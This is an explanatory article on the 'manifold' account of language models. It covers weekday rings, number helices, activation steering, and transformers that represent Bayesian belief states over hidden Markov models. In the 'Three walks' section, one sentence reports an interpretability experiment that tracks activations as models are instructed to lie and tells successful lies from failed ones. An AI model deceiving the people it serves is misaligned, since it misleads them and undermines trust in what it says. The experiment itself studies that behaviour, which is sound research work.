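# Do language models predict text by moving along learned manifolds, and is that a world model?

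## What does it mean to say that a language model walks a learned manifold?

The manifold account of language models holds that training arranges the numbers a model computes internally along curved, low-dimensional surfaces (manifolds), and that the model predicts text by moving its internal state along them as it processes each new word. Two lines of research led to this account. One compared models with ideal Bayesian reasoners, which update their probabilities by a fixed rule when they get new evidence. The other mapped how models store concepts such as weekdays, years and emotions, and found rings and curves where earlier work had mostly looked for straight directions. The word "manifold" does not always refer to the same object in the two lines of research, and "moving" can mean at least three different things.

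### From text to a point on a simplex

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often 50,000 or more. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. The model first replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that many of the experiments use, the list has 4,096 numbers.

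Each layer then adds an update to that vector. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) writes the vector after a layer as the sum of the vector before it, an update from attention, and an update from a small feedforward network. Attention passes information between tokens, and in models that write from left to right it draws only on the current token and earlier ones. The feedforward network handles each token's vector separately. Every layer reads from a token's vector and adds to it instead of replacing it, so researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. A text of 1,000 tokens in a model of 32 layers gives 32,000 activations, each a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

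To predict the next token, the model scores each entry in the vocabulary by comparing the last token's final activation with a stored vector for that entry. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results sum to 1. With only three candidates and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Every such list of probabilities is a point on a probability simplex, the set of all lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. For three tokens the simplex is a triangle, where each corner gives one token a probability of 1 and the centre gives all three the same probability. For 50,000 tokens it has 49,999 dimensions.

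On the podcast episode AI + a16z's *What's Missing Between LLMs and AGI* (2026), the Columbia University computer scientist Vishal Misra gives the prompt "protein" as an example. Most of the probability for the next word goes to "synthesis" and "shake". Once either word is added, the likely continuations all concern one topic, biology for "synthesis" or the gym for "shake". The extra token moves the prediction far across the simplex, and since the final activation determines the prediction, the activation must have changed too. In this weak sense every transformer predicts by movement. The manifold account is the further claim that the movement stays within a thin, curved part of the space.

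### Curves, dimensions and the distance from Monday to Thursday

A manifold is a curve or surface that looks flat close up but may bend as a whole. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it, and its ambient dimension is the dimension of the space around it. For example, a tangled thread on the floor of a room has an intrinsic dimension of one and an ambient dimension of three. The distance between two points along the thread can be much longer than the straight-line distance between them.

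Suppose a model places the seven weekdays evenly on a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are 51.4 degrees apart. Monday and Tuesday are then almost as far apart in a straight line (0.87) as along the circle (0.90). Monday and Thursday are three steps, or 154.3 degrees, apart, and the difference is larger: 1.95 in a straight line and 2.69 along the circle. The midpoint of that arc falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, but the midpoint of the straight line is inside the circle, only 0.22 from the centre. It is 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, and 1.22 from the furthest, Saturday.

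Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, found such a circle in Llama 3.1 8B when they asked it questions like which day comes five days after Sunday. But seven points in a ring do not by themselves make a curve. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) uses the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the idea that every point on a fitted manifold stands for a meaningful value of the concept, and leaves open the possibility that the arcs merely join seven separate states. Years and temperatures have obvious intermediate values, but it is less clear what use a model would have for a point a third of the way from Tuesday to Wednesday.

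The word "manifold" also covers structures of very different sizes. The weekday ring is a one-dimensional curve for a single family of inputs. Mabrok hypothesizes more broadly that all the activations a model can produce at a given layer lie on one smooth surface. Across six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, Mabrok estimates that this surface's intrinsic dimension is 1 to 3 per cent of the activation space's dimension. For the smallest GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 entries, that is 8 to 23 dimensions, compared with one for the ring. The hypothesis fails for raw token vectors, before any layer has acted on them. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* tested these vectors in several open models and frequently rejected even a looser structure than a manifold. Mabrok therefore restricts the empirical claim to activations from the first layer onward.

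A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if it bends enough, so fitting one to known activations proves little. The claim that a model walks a learned manifold is meaningful only if a simple curve fits those activations and activations from new texts also fall near it.

### How researchers look for structure

Nobody can see 4,096 dimensions, and each of the usual tools for analysing them has a limitation when applied to curves. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. For the weekday circle, it gives two directions with 50 per cent of the variance each. The circle is a one-dimensional curve, but PCA gives two dimensions because it measures the flat space that contains the curve.

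The opposite error, claiming a curve without evidence of a bend, is also possible. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) describes how, in small models trained on artificial tasks, certain internal vectors spread out along a smooth curve during training, with 84 to 90 per cent of their variance on the first principal component. That high share is good evidence that the vectors are close to one-dimensional, but it is no evidence that they curve, since vectors on a perfectly straight line would have all their variance on that component.

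A linear probe is a linear map that researchers train to predict some quantity from a model's activations. On the weekday circle, the best linear probe for the day's number, from 1 to 7, would recover only about two-thirds of the variance, because Sunday (7) is next to Monday (1). A probe for the day's two coordinates on the circle would recover them exactly. A weak result can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong quantity. If a probe does well, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it.

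The linear representation hypothesis underlies much of this work. It holds that a model encodes each concept as a single direction in activation space. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* presents a version in which the distance along the direction gives the concept's intensity. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, and a model presumably needs many more concepts than that. But the space has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in it have an average cosine, ignoring sign, of about 0.012, where 0 is perpendicular and 1 is parallel. Storing more features than there are dimensions, with some overlap and interference, is called superposition.

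Sparse autoencoders are the standard tool for undoing superposition. They are auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction will match one concept. They tend to break curved structures into fragments. For example, Goodfire describes a curve on which a language model arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from perfect rhymes such as "door" through "car" to "wire". The autoencoder covered that curve with 23 features, and automated labelling described them in terms such as words beginning with "Hor" or "Port", never in terms of rhyme.

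A representation can be curved and still count as linear under some principled definitions, as Goodfire notes. The weekday circle, for example, lies in a flat plane, and a linear map can recover its coordinates. The manifold account conflicts with a narrower view of linearity, in which each concept has one straight direction.

### The claim in its proponents' words

Misra and Goodfire describe language models in similar terms but refer to different manifolds. On an October 2025 podcast, summarised on the episode page *Columbia CS Professor* (2025), Misra said that "LLMs currently navigate through this known Bayesian manifold". Misra also infers from this a limit on what such models can discover. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* says that "the internal computation of language models follows trajectories on manifolds".

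*Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives the technical version of Misra's statement. It examines value vectors, the content that attention takes from one token's activation and passes on to others. In the last layer of several open models, the main axis along which these vectors vary tracks the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of its spread that is zero when the model is certain. A position on this manifold therefore corresponds to how uncertain the prediction is. "Bayesian" here refers to inference about latent variables, quantities that shape the text without appearing in it, such as the task a prompt sets, rather than to uncertainty about the model's own weights.

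A position on Goodfire's manifold represents the emotion a story conveys. Goodfire connects this to the Bayesian picture by treating each moment in the story as a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible values of a latent variable given the text so far. That step needs care because the arrangement of a concept's values (concept geometry) differs from the arrangement of beliefs about them (belief geometry). The weekday circle is concept geometry. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to Monday and Thursday. If it encoded that belief as the average of the two days' positions, its activation would lie at the midpoint of the straight line between them, 0.22 of the radius from the centre. A point inside the circle, where there are no days, could therefore still represent a valid belief. A full map of beliefs about seven days would also need six dimensions, so it could not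 fit in the plane of the circle.

### Three walks

A model's activations can be arranged in a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. The layer-to-layer walk runs up a single column. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) treats the transformer as a system that takes one discrete step per layer. *Representations in Motion* (2026) follows individual prompts up the column in an experiment on lying. At each layer it projects the activation onto three directions, which separate true from false statements, honest from lying instructions, and successful from failed lies. The result is a path in three dimensions. The number of steps depends on the model's depth, not the length of the text, and no new words are added along the way. Mabrok gives each layer its own surface, and the state passes from one surface to the next, so this is not strictly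 a walk along one manifold.

The token-to-token walk runs along a row. Goodfire took the activation at the last token of each sentence in short stories, fitted a manifold to these activations and plotted each story as a path across it. Goodfire's sentence and Misra's both most naturally describe this walk, since each step brings new evidence. Nothing literally moves, though, because in a model that reads from left to right, the activation for an early token doesn't change when later tokens arrive. The "moving state" is a series of separate vectors that attention connects.

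These two paths can have different shapes. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) separately measures how sharply the representation changes direction from one word to the next and how much a single word's representation bends as it passes through the layers.

The third kind of walk is steering, in which an experimenter changes the model's activations during a run in order to change its output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits an activation manifold to a model's activations for a family of related inputs, and a behaviour manifold to its output distributions for the same inputs. Pushing the state along the activation manifold made the outputs follow the behaviour manifold, while pushing it in a straight line took it off the activation manifold and produced unnatural outputs.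 *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that straight-line steering often forces the state off the manifold and has unintended effects. These experiments show how the model behaves once someone has put it in a given state, but not whether ordinary text ever puts it in that state.

### Four claims in one

The manifold account bundles together four claims that could be true or false separately:

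1. Activations lie on or near low-dimensional curved sets.
2. Context moves the state along those sets.
3. Position on them causes the prediction.
4. The same geometry serves in many contexts.

A model's activations for the weekdays could form a ring because of word statistics, even if no later layer uses the ring. The claim about shape would then be true, but the claim about cause would be false. To test for shape, a researcher fits a curve to activations from some texts, then checks that activations from other texts lie near it and that a straight line fits them less well. To test for movement, the researcher uses prompts that add evidence gradually. The model's state should move along the curve in the direction the evidence supports, without jumping from one part of the curve to another.

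Causation is harder to establish because it requires an intervention. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the entropy axis at single layers of Pythia-410M, a small open model, the local geometry broke down, but the model's Bayesian-like behaviour did not degrade in proportion. They conclude that the axis is a readout of uncertainty and that the computation does not have to pass through it. Reuse can be tested by fitting the curve on one kind of prompt and trying it on another. If every kind needs its own curve, the model has separate local maps instead of a general one.

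Even all four together would not make a manifold a world model. A world model is an internal structure that corresponds to the states and transitions of some domain and that the network uses to predict or act. A toy network from Goodfire shows the difference. It takes an image of a car in a valley, the car's momentum and a push to the left or right, and predicts the next image. The activations for different positions of the car lie in order along a curve. Steering along the curve moves the car smoothly up and down the hill in the predicted image, while steering along a straight line garbles the image or makes the car jump elsewhere. The curve represents the car's possible positions, but where the car goes next also depends on its momentum and the push, which the curve doesn't represent. Similarly, the weekday ring represents the days, but for a model of the week, something in the network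 must also compute that three days after Monday is Thursday.

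## Why would predicting the next token call for a geometry of beliefs?

Researchers found the weekday ring by looking inside a trained model. With computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, they can instead start from the process that generates a text and derive what an ideal predictor of that text has to keep track of. This gives them a shape to look for in a network. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) first did this with transformers in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, and most later work on belief geometry builds on their experiment.

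### Hidden states and beliefs about them

A hidden Markov model is a random process with a set of hidden states. At each step it emits a token and then either stays in its current state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on that state. An observer sees only the tokens. The hidden state is the latent variable here, so the observer's belief state is a distribution over the hidden states.

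Take a process with two hidden states and two tokens, A and B. State 1 emits A with probability 0.8, and state 2 emits it with probability 0.3. After each token, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9. An observer starts with the belief (0.5, 0.5) and then sees an A. Bayes' rule multiplies each state's probability by its chance of emitting A, which gives 0.40 and 0.15, and divides both by their total, 0.55, so the belief becomes (0.727, 0.273). The process may have switched states after emitting the A, so the probability that state 1 emits the next token is slightly lower, at 0.9 × 0.727 + 0.1 × 0.273 = 0.682, which leaves 0.318 for state 2. The probability of another A is 0.8 × 0.682 + 0.3 × 0.318 = 0.641, up from 0.55 at the start.

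Both steps fit into one formula. For each token x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. For the token A, the rows are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.27). If η is the current belief, written as a row of numbers, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries. It is also the probability that the observer gave to x beforehand. For the first A the numerator is (0.375, 0.175) and the denominator is 0.55, and the result is (0.682, 0.318) again.

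The belief depends on the order of the tokens. The belief in state 1 is 0.404 after AB and 0.505 after BA, so an observer who only counted A's and B's would lose information. However many A's arrive in a row, the belief in state 1 never rises above 0.851, because the process could always have just switched states.

### Why the next token is not enough

If an observer knew the current hidden state, the earlier tokens would add nothing to the prediction. The belief state therefore contains all the information the past holds about the future. It is less obvious why a network trained only to predict the next token should keep all of it.

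In the two-state process, the probability of an A is 0.3 plus half the belief in state 1, so either number determines the other. Shai and colleagues separate the two with a different process, called Z1R, which repeats a cycle of a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who has seen nothing gives a 1 a probability of one half. An observer who has seen "10" knows that the process is about to emit either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal chances, so the probability is again one half. It is also one half after "01", because the random bit is next. But if the next token is a 1 in all three cases, the probability that another 1 follows is one third in the first case, one half in the second and zero in the third. A predictor that merged the three beliefs because they give the same probability for the next token couldn't give the right probability for the token after it in all three cases. Since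 training scores the network on every token, merging them increases its loss.

This argument is strongest for recurrent networks, which carry a single running state forward and lose whatever it leaves out. A transformer can use attention to go back to earlier tokens, so it could in principle work out the belief afresh at each position and keep only what the next token requires. Shai and colleagues concede that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious". They propose as a hypothesis that the full belief is present somewhere across the layers at each position. (Next-latent prediction, a training method in which a model also learns to predict its own next internal state, adds a direct pressure to keep it.)

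Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate exactly the same text, so the text alone does not determine which hidden states the beliefs are about. These models all give the same distribution over possible futures after each past. The theory therefore predicts the geometry of beliefs about the states of a minimal model, one with no more states than are needed to produce those distributions.

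### How a simple process produces a fractal

Each token updates the belief by its own function. In the two-state process, once the belief has settled into its long-run range, the belief in state 1 is between 0.333 and 0.851 after an A, and between 0.134 and 0.595 after a B. These ranges overlap, and the reachable beliefs fill the interval from 0.134 to 0.851.

If the process keeps its state with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, older tokens matter less, and the possible beliefs split into two clusters. The belief lies between 0.535 and 0.554 if the last token is A, and between 0.436 and 0.452 if it is B. No text leads to a belief in the gap. Each cluster splits again according to the second-to-last token, then according to the token before that, and so on without end. The set of possible beliefs is therefore a fractal, which means its structure repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

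With three hidden states, the beliefs lie in a triangle instead of on a line. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), in *Why would belief states have a fractal structure*, compare the updates to a "chaos game", which draws a fractal by plotting one point after another. The player starts with any point and repeatedly applies one of three functions, picked at random, each of which shrinks the triangle and moves it to a different place. For an observer of a hidden Markov model, each new token determines which function is applied. Fractals are common among randomly chosen hidden Markov models, though some processes, such as Z1R, have only a handful of beliefs.

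A fractal of this kind is not a smooth manifold, because it shows new gaps at every magnification. The triangle around it is a flat two-dimensional region. Finding such a fractal in a network would therefore support the claims that activations occupy few dimensions and that context moves them in an orderly way, but not the claim that they lie on a curved surface.

### Looking for the fractal in a transformer

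The main test by Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it keeps its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The state it arrives in emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. The first A moves an observer's belief from the centre of the triangle to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and the beliefs after longer texts form a fractal.

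The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next letter. It had four layers with one attention head each, activations of 64 numbers, and a context of ten tokens. They then ran every possible input through it, calculated the exact belief for each one, and fit a linear probe by regression from the 64 numbers to the belief's three probabilities. The fractal appeared when they applied the probe to the final layer's activations. The mean squared error was 0.0004, so the probe typically missed by a few hundredths on a triangle whose sides are 1.41 long.

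A regression with 64 input variables can fit a lot by accident, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually over training, and the fit improved as the network's predictions did. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs, pairing each activation with some other input's belief, the regression sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

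They also trained a network on a process called RRXOR, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. RRXOR has five hidden states and 36 reachable beliefs, and many of these beliefs imply the same prediction for the next token. This time no single layer contained the belief geometry, but a linear map recovered it from the activations of all the layers joined into one long vector. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95 (R² is the share of variance explained, and 1 is a perfect fit). For distances between next-token predictions, the R² was only 0.31.

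The theory allows this, because the final layer needs only the information that predicts the next token, and the network can drop other distinctions before then. But the result is weaker evidence than the one for Mess3, because the regression used a much longer vector and had only 36 beliefs to fit, which gave it far more freedom. Good prediction also doesn't require the geometry to be linear. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Trained networks do represent them linearly, but this is a result of training and doesn't follow from the theory of optimal prediction.

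### Is the fractal built in?

Adam Shai first announced the Mess3 result on the forum LessWrong in April 2024, in a post also titled *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. Wentworth commented that the fractal was largely an artefact of how the post visualised the data. Shai replied that the picture is a single linear projection of the activations, with no other processing, and Wentworth withdrew the objection.

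Wentworth and Lorell then made a subtler version of the point in their explainer. Any system that tracks Mess3's hidden state by Bayes' rule will have beliefs that form this fractal, so the shape is "baked into" the task. Finding it in the activations means only that the network represents the probability of each hidden state linearly.

This is logically right, and Shai doesn't dispute it. He said in the thread that his team chose Mess3 because its beliefs form such an intricate pattern that the prediction would be easy to falsify. Simplex (2025), the research organisation that Shai and Paul Riechers founded, adds that the geometry comes from updating beliefs about the generator, not from the letter sequences themselves or from the generator, which has just three states. The main finding is that the network, which saw only letters, represents probabilities over states it never observed. The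 fractal is a detailed check on that finding, because a crude approximation would blur the smaller gaps. But Wentworth and Lorell describe the recovered fractal as very noisy, which limits the check and would make the pattern hard to spot for anyone who didn't already know what to look for.

They still thought the result could matter a great deal, because it might let researchers work backward from a network's activations to the latent variables it tracks. Researchers could take a network trained on real text, look for self-similar sets in its activations, and infer the variables from the symmetries of those sets.

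Another comment on Shai's post raised a problem that no amount of detail in the fractal can solve. In Mess3, beliefs and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other. With the parameters above, the probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in A's state, and the same holds for B and C. The next-token probabilities therefore form a smaller copy of the same fractal. A network that had learned only to predict the next letter well would have to encode those probabilities in its final layer in some form, so finding the fractal there is not much of a surprise. (It is not quite automatic, because of the softmax: the final layer has to encode the logarithms of the probabilities linearly and not the probabilities themselves.)

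Mess3 therefore can't show that a transformer keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token. Better evidence has to come from processes like RRXOR, where the belief state and the next-token distribution differ, or from how the network computes its beliefs.

### How attention bends the update

The update formula computes each belief recursively from the one before, but an attention layer processes all the tokens in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies how one-layer transformers handle this mismatch by training them on many versions of Mess3.

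They found that attention replaces the chain of updates with a sum. It starts from the long-run frequencies of the hidden states. For each token so far, it adds the correction that this token would justify if it were the only one the observer had seen, and it shrinks the correction according to how long ago the token appeared. In the two-state process above, each further step back multiplies the correction by 0.8. The sum is exact for one token but drifts away from the true belief after that:

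| Tokens so far | Exact belief in state 1 | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| AA | 0.781 | 0.827 |
| AAA | 0.824 | 0.944 |
| AAAA | 0.841 | 1.037 |

The second A should count for less than the first, because the observer already half expected it. A sum of independent corrections can't account for this, and by the fourth A the sum is no longer a valid probability.

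In the trained networks, the activations just after attention formed a fractal that closely matched what the sum predicts and differed visibly from the belief fractal. The feedforward network then stretched and compressed this fractal into the belief fractal. As the theory predicts, the attention weights hardly depended on which letters were present, and they fell by a constant factor with each step back. In Mess3 this factor is 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, so it is 0.55 when x = 0.15.

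If x is greater than one third, the factor is negative. The process is then more likely to leave its state than it would be by chance, so a token counts as evidence for a state at one step and against it at the next. Attention weights cannot be negative, so the theory implies that a single attention head will fail. Single-head networks did learn an incomplete geometry and made worse predictions. With two heads, one supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones, and the network learned the correct geometry. This result is harder to dismiss than the fractal because the theory correctly predicted which networks would fail and why.

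The account has some gaps. It fits best when the hidden states' preference for their own letters is moderate, and it gets the sign of the token embeddings wrong at the first two positions. Piotrowski and colleagues also have no formula for the feedforward network's warping. Deeper models might not need such a rough approximation, because the matrices for successive tokens can be multiplied in pairs, then in pairs of pairs. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses this to construct a transformer that approximates the full update with a depth that grows only as the logarithm of the text's length, but the construction doesn't show whether training finds that solution.

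### Many small beliefs instead of one large one

A belief about which of n hidden states is the true one takes n − 1 numbers. Twelve independent yes-or-no facts about a text have 4,096 combinations, so a joint belief about them would fill an activation vector in Llama 3.1 8B. But if the facts stay independent given the text, the model needs only twelve numbers, one probability for each fact. Commenters on the Wentworth and Lorell post guessed in 2024 that networks would do this.

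*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton et al., 2026) tested the idea with five processes running in parallel. Three were versions of Mess3. The other two were generalised hidden Markov models, which have the same update formula but whose state vector need not be a list of probabilities. Each combination of the five outputs had its own token, giving 432 in total, and nothing in a token indicated that it had parts. A joint representation of the five states would need 242 dimensions, while separate representations would need 2 each, or 10 in total.

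The trained transformers used about as many dimensions as separate representations need. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the activations, whereas a joint representation would have required 135. Larger networks gave similar results, even though their 480-dimensional activations had enough room for a joint representation. The researchers also varied one process at a time while holding the other four fixed, to find the directions that represented each process. The five sets of directions were nearly perpendicular to one another. Even the token embeddings, before any layer had acted on them, reflected the five hidden processes.

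To test whether the networks were biased toward this arrangement or used it only because it lost no information, the researchers replaced some of the tokens with random ones. Each replacement randomizes all five parts of a token at once, so an observer who can't tell which tokens are random can't update the five beliefs separately without losing information. At every level of noise, the networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. With 20 per cent noise, the activations stayed near ten dimensions. With more noise, they slowly expanded into more dimensions, recovering the lost accuracy.

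In each of the five processes, the state vector and the prediction for that process's next output determine each other. The experiment therefore shows how a network arranges several predictions, but like Mess3, it can't show that the network keeps more than the next token requires. The preference for separate parts could also come partly from the output step. For independent processes, the logarithm of a token's probability is a sum with one term for each process, and the model can easily build its final scores from such a sum.

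Here the theory contains a curved manifold. Two independent yes-or-no facts have four combinations, so a joint belief about them is a point in a tetrahedron. The beliefs in which the facts are independent form a saddle-shaped surface inside it. Two probabilities, one for each fact, fully specify any belief on this surface, so the same beliefs can also be represented as points in a flat square. In the experiment with five independent processes, the transformers learned the higher-dimensional equivalent of the square.

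### A walker on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) gives an example in which the hidden structure is an actual map. A walker starts at the origin of a square grid, moves left, right, up or down at each step, and must reach a fixed endpoint after exactly 20 steps. All paths that do so are equally likely. Small transformers received up to eight moves and predicted the next one.

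The walker's future depends only on its position and the time, and with no obstacles the next-step probabilities have a closed form. Suppose the walker has to return to the origin and is two squares to the right of it after eight moves. It moves left next with probability 0.34, right with 0.17, and up or down with 0.24 each. The observer can work out the position exactly by adding up the moves, so the belief state reduces to a single point on the map.

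The study found two stages in the transformers. Just after the first attention block, the activations encoded the walker's average displacement per step along each axis and the logarithm of the time. These three quantities explained between 86 and 99 per cent of the variance in the activations. Each move contributed a vector for its direction, with opposite moves pointing in opposite directions, and attention averaged these vectors with nearly equal weights. The second stage then turned the position into next-step probabilities.

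One version of the task placed obstacles so that three positions had the same next-step probabilities but different probabilities for later steps. The transformers still represented these positions separately, much as the RRXOR network separated beliefs that gave the same next-token probabilities. This separation may be a by-product of how the transformers calculate position, rather than evidence that training rewards keeping information that matters only later. Averaging the moves is a simple calculation that gives the position whether or not the next step depends on it.

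The first stage was also largely the same across tasks. Activations after attention had a similarity of 0.95 to 0.97, on a scale from 0 to 1, between well-trained networks with different endpoints or obstacles. The similarity dropped sharply after the feedforward network, in one comparison from 0.82 to 0.43.

The researchers trained 60 recurrent networks on the same walks. These networks predicted just as well, and linear probes could read the position from their activations, but the position was mixed in with other information and never formed a separate stage. The task determines what information a network needs to predict well, but the architecture also affects how clearly that information shows up as a geometry.

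### From random letters to English

Large language models aren't specially trained on processes like Mess3, but they can learn one from a long enough prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families strings of 20,000 random letters generated by 40 different hidden Markov models. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the exact beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

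Balcells and colleagues also addressed the objection about next-token probabilities. In two of their four families of processes, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did. In a third family, this held for only about half of the processes in most of the models. There was no difference for Mess3, where none is theoretically possible. The researchers also shifted the activations at the last ten positions to encode the belief from a different history, and the models' predictions changed to match that belief. Shifting the activations towards a random belief had no such effect.

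This is much better evidence of belief geometry in real language models than the original fractal, but it has weaknesses. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as accurately as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters. For most families, strings with no long-range structure also scored surprisingly high, so some of the fit comes from general properties of the activations. It remains unclear whether the information beyond the next token affects any later prediction.

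The prompts were also random letters. Every test so far depends on having an exact answer to compare the network with. The same is true of the "Bayesian wind tunnels" of Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, small tasks with a known posterior. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) names this as the advantage of the approach, because the experimenter specifies the process and so can calculate the geometry and its dimension before checking whether the network has learned them. Nobody can do that calculation for English. The original experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and their statistics stayed constant over time. English has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, and its statistics change with the author and the subject.

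The theory still applies formally, because any distribution over texts can come from some hidden Markov model, if the number of states may be infinite. But this result doesn't identify the states of English. A full belief about them would also have far more dimensions than any model's activations, so a language model must compress it. Shai and colleagues leave open which distinctions survive the compression. Compression would be easier if the states had independent parts, but a text's topic, tone and grammar are unlikely to be as independent as five random processes. Experimenters can still know what the model should believe if they plant a latent variable in natural-looking text.

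## What shapes have been found in language models, and where do they come from?

Language models trained on ordinary text represent some concepts as rings and curves. Researchers observed these shapes before they could explain them. The leading explanation is that words with close meanings, such as "March" and "April", appear near each other more often than words with distant meanings, and that training turns this regularity into a curve.

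### Circles, helices and open curves

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the weekday circle without searching specifically for weekdays. They took sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and on Mistral 7B, and grouped the autoencoders' directions into clusters that point roughly the same way. They then rebuilt the model's activations from each cluster's directions alone and plotted the result. In layer 7 of GPT-2, one cluster responded to weekdays, one to months and one to years of the twentieth century, and the plot of each was a ring in calendar order. Mistral 7B had rings for weekdays and months. The rings usually showed up in the second and third principal components because the first measured how strongly the concept was present, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

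A two-dimensional cloud of points could be a single feature or two features plotted together, such as latitude and longitude. Engels and colleagues count a cloud as one feature only if no rotation of the axes splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active at the same time. They scored 1,000 clusters from GPT-2 on both criteria, and weekdays ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. They could interpret few of the other clusters, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

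They also asked the models 49 questions about weekdays, such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 has the ring too, but it got only 8 right, about as many as guessing would give. So calendar arithmetic can't explain why the ring is there, at least in GPT-2.

Numbers have a more elaborate shape. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes what happened when the integers from 0 to 360 were run through GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The activations had strong repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and their first principal component rose in a nearly straight line from 0 to 99. The paper models this structure as a generalised helix, made of one line and four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. (The circle with period 2 has only two points, one for even numbers and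 one for odd.) The numbers 27 and 37 share a position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 because they have the same last digit. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 100 and have different positions along the line.

Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B have similar helices. The helix doesn't fully describe how any of these models represents numbers. In GPT-J, the first principal component jumps at 100, which suggests a different representation for three-digit numbers. For integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, the helix also preserved less of what the model uses than the same number of principal components did.

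Concepts with two ends, such as ages or the letters of the alphabet, form open curves instead of rings. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted GPT-2's representations of the years 1900 to 1999 in three dimensions and found a winding open curve. They also found that Mistral 7B's weekday and month circles weave up and down through a third dimension, which flat plots had hidden. In an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, the dates of the year formed a loop, and so did the names of colours, in the order of the colour wheel.

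### What distance along a curve means

Modell and colleagues also proposed a theory of what such curves measure. They describe a concept as a set of values with a distance between any two. For instance, years lie on a line, and dates on a circle of 365 days. They assume that each value has its own direction in activation space and that, for nearby values, the cosine of the angle between two directions depends only on the distance between the values.

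These assumptions imply that length along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept. Two vectors of length 1 whose cosine is c are √(2 − 2c) apart. If the cosine for values a small distance d apart is 1 − ad², where a is a constant, their vectors are √(2a) × d apart. Equal small steps in the concept therefore give equal small steps in activation space. These steps add up to the length along the curve, so the proportionality holds however much the curve bends, though it need not hold for straight-line distance across a bend.

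To test this, the researchers estimated distances along each curve by adding up short steps between neighbouring points. For dates of the year, these distances had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates. GPT-2's years were almost perfectly in order along the curve, but recent years were too far apart. The fit improved to 0.99 when the researchers placed each year at the logarithm of its distance from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. On that scale, the decade from 1980 to 1990 is more than three times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. The researchers tried this scale only after the ordinary one had failed, so it describes one model well but would need testing on others to count as a prediction.

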